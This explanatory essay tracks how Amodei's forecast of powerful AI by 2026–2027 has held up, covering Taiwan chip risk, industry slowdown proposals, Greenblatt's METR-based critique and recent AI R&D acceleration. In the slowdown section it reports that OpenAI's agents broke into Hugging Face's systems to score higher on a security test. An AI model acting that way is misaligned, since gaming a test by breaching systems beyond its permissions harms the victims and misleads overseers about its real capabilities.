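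Events since then favour Amodei's view but do not settle the matter. In late 2025 many commentators thought that AI agents needed a breakthrough such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. Wiblin saw no progress on this, yet within two months programmers were handing whole projects to agents. His best explanation was that more computing power, data and reinforcement learning had worked again. Amodei has one remaining doubt, a chance of about 5% that AI's ability will not fully carry over to work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

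### Taiwan

Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips rely on other companies to manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war or blockade would leave existing clusters running but would stop them from growing. Other countries could not quickly replace the factories because the stock of chip-printing machines grows slowly. China could not quickly replace them either. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it was several years behind the United States in producing such chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

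The disaster has not happened. Computing capacity was still tripling each year in mid-2026, and the shortage since then has come from demand. But the dependence on Taiwan remains, and two years without a disaster are weak evidence about the next two. In February 2026 Amodei still mentioned an invasion of Taiwan, along with turmoil at several AI companies, as something that could delay powerful AI by ten years. He put the chance of such a delay at about 5%.

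### A deliberate slowdown

Amodei's 2024 list included only obstacles that the industry would not have chosen. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

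In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of badly behaved agents might do if they were more capable. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Altman agreed on the need to slow down.

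On November 30, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The release will come some time after that, though some headlines described the change as a delay to the release itself. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the training delay in January.

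Six weeks hardly matters to a forecast measured in years, but Amodei's proposals for the industry could matter more. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Over four generations of models, the longer waits would add up to between eight months and a year, though the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models during them. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The "mild delay" he predicted in 2024 might have been about that long, but this one would happen because AI was improving too quickly.

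Anthropic cannot slow the arrival of powerful AI alone. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one waits, another can reach powerful AI at nearly the same date. Partly for this reason, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would set the pace for every company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

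## Has the forecast held up so far?

Powerful AI had not arrived by early December 2026 and almost certainly won't before the year ends, but it could still arrive in 2027. AI has improved faster than many forecasters expected and can now prove famous theorems, but people still direct much of its work and supply most of the judgement. Amodei's latest estimate, from June 2026, implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, roughly consistent with the "mild delay" he expected in 2024.

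### How the forecast changed

In *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (August 2023), Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach roughly human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. A model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. He was vaguer about harder thresholds, such as AI taking over most AI research, but suspected they would all come within a few years. Patel later told Amodei that the forecast about conversation had been right, but that he himself had expected a model that good to automate much of office work.

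Anthropic worded its March 2025 forecast to the White House more firmly on its website, where it used the words "we expect", than in the submission itself, where it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). The submission also includes a more definite claim with a later deadline, that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Both documents list fewer properties of powerful AI than Amodei's essay does. They include intellect "matching or exceeding" a Nobel Prize winner's but leave out the millions of copies, so a system could meet Anthropic's description before it met Amodei's.

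Three months later, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told a House of Representatives committee that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027 (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

In February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel asked Amodei when an AI that had spent six months working for Patel would make him as happy as a human video editor who had done the same. Amodei answered that a country of geniuses could do the job. He had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that this was one to two years away, or maybe one to three, and he was 90% sure it would arrive within ten. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws hold for another year or two, powerful AI is likely.

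| Date | Statement | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A model that passes for an educated person could be two or three years away | August 2025 to August 2026, for this lower bar |
| October 2024 | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| November 2024 | The straight line gives 2026 or 2027; a mild delay is most likely | Somewhat after 2026–2027 |
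| March 2025, website | "We expect" it | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| March 2025, submission | "Could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027 | Late 2026 at the earliest, January 2029 at the latest |
| June 2025 (Clark) | "Could be buildable" | By late 2026 or early 2027, if all goes well |
| January 2026 | Could be one to two years away, or considerably further | Early 2027 at the earliest |
| February 2026 | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | Even odds by some point between early 2027 and early 2029; 90% by early 2036 |
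| June 2026 | Likely if scaling continues for a year or two | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped. In October 2024 it was the start of 2026, about fifteen months away. In June 2026 it was mid-2027, twelve months away, so it had come about three months closer in twenty months. A forecast that stays a year or two away deserves some suspicion. But the earliest date was never his best guess, which has hardly moved. The version on Anthropic's website is the most likely to be wrong, because it leaves out both the "could" and the possibility of delay.

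### Greenblatt's critique

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, published the most detailed challenge to that version in November 2025. Greenblatt began by turning the definition into a practical test. With almost no human help, powerful AI should be able to do:

- AI research and development, at least as fast as people would advance it;
- nearly all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any one company in most fields;
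- the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI clearly can't do these things by the start of July 2027, the forecast is false. This deadline is generous because it counts the whole first half of the year as "early 2027". Greenblatt thought AI research would be the easiest of these to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and thought it would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough. He assumed Anthropic's prediction meant a probability of roughly 50%. He wrote that one miss at those odds would prove little, but that Anthropic should admit it and adjust.

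His main argument came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models try the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds, t the time a person needs, and β how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. (A horizon of 16 hours refers to the human's working time. The model may need far less.) The trend pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026, or 3 hours if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. That is a long way from automating research.

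Greenblatt worked backwards from an assumed arrival of powerful AI in March 2027. He took the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and compressed it to about 60% of its length.

| Date | What should have happened by then |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive and usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as productive; two-week tasks |
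| September 2026 | About 5 times as productive; tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row.

An obvious objection is that AI will speed up its own development and so outpace any trend. He replied that engineering is only one input, so even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself, because AI had gone from barely managing software work on its own to doing it decently in eighteen months, a short history to extrapolate from. He therefore gave a 15% chance that engineers would be more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026. But he thought even full automation of engineering might come one to four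 years before powerful AI, because AI would still have to master the work that engineers don't do.

### What METR has measured since

Progress was faster than the trend predicted. At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March that already looked much too conservative, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

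METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

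A work week is about 40 hours, two and a half times what the trend predicted. Greenblatt halves this kind of figure before comparing it with his milestones, because work inside an AI company is messier than METR's tasks. That leaves 20 hours, or two and a half working days. AI has done better than he expected, since he expected it to complete day-long tasks. But on the path to March 2027, it should have passed this point before June and been completing many-month tasks by September.

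This conclusion holds even if the measurements are far off. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The bottom of that range is still slightly above the old trend, and the top, once halved, is 46 hours, well short of the two-week tasks due in June. Errors this large are plausible because, as of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

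The same proportional increase in task length, measured by how long people take, is also harder for AI to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the growth before 2025 easy, but not the growth in 2026, because by then the best models were past that range.

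A more damaging objection is that the horizons don't carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, METR-style estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap at OpenAI had widened since June. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the exact multiples are uncertain. But they are so far above Greenblatt's factor of two that his conversion probably overstates what AI can do.

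Progress looks much closer to the March 2027 path when measured by how much AI speeds up its own development. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15–20%. Anthropic later gave METR access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. Both findings are reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Greenblatt calculates that a gain of that size would require engineers to work something like ten times as fast. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3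 times this year.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

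### Greenblatt's change of mind

By April 2026, Greenblatt had already raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He reported the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering). New models had exceeded his expectations twice in a row, and he had tried them on much larger tasks than METR's.

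Greenblatt set AI to work on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. With an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders, it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. Projects like these suit AI because it can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so few mistakes are fatal. Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizons on such work were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be 4 times longer.

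AI did worse when it needed good ideas. On a hard problem in AI research, it made from a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress, mostly through small adjustments. He found that its judgement was poor in many fields and was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. His median date for when AI would contribute more to AI research than all human researchers was early 2031. So even after the change, he expected powerful AI years later than Anthropic did.

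### Powerful AI against AI in December 2026

AI comes closest to Amodei's definition of powerful AI in mathematics. His essay gives proving unsolved theorems as an example of what such AI can do, and AI has now settled two major open problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Volunteers who maintain Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A month earlier OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by Lance Fortnow, describes the machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm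 that a Claude model had found with no human input.

But the definition requires this across most relevant fields. In biology, the results Amodei predicted have not yet arrived. He wrote in June that there would "soon" be many treatments that work very well, and asked regulators to prepare for them. In February, his remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel.

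METR's November update included tests of this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A Nobel-level scientist has to decide which questions are worth years of work, and these results suggest that AI is not yet good at much smaller decisions of the same kind.

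AI also does not yet work as independently as Amodei's definition requires. Decrypt reported that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute. A horizon of a work week means the model fails about half of the tasks of that length, and an employee who failed that often would need close supervision.

Running the millions of copies is probably less of an obstacle. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, and eight chips can run 50 copies of a model at once, a one-gigawatt cluster could run about four million copies. Those assumptions are rough, but Anthropic projected in 2025 that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, which leaves plenty of room for error.

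In February, Amodei suggested a simpler check. He told Patel that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it, and added, "We don't have that now." In June he still placed it in the future, and when he called for a slower pace in September, he assumed that the most dangerous models were yet to come.

### What other forecasters expect

METR's report on Anthropic moved several forecasters towards Amodei's dates. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027, by Greenblatt's reading. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of that scenario. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In *AI is dramatically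 accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In the spring, Cotra's median date for AI overtaking humans in AI research had been early 2030.

The main disagreement is whether the acceleration compounds. Better models can do more research, which should produce better models, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit almost at once. The shortage could still slow progress later, and some new algorithms may only work in larger training runs. Davidson now expects AI research to be fully automated much sooner than before, but thinks runaway progress after that is far from inevitable.

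Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil remains much more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.
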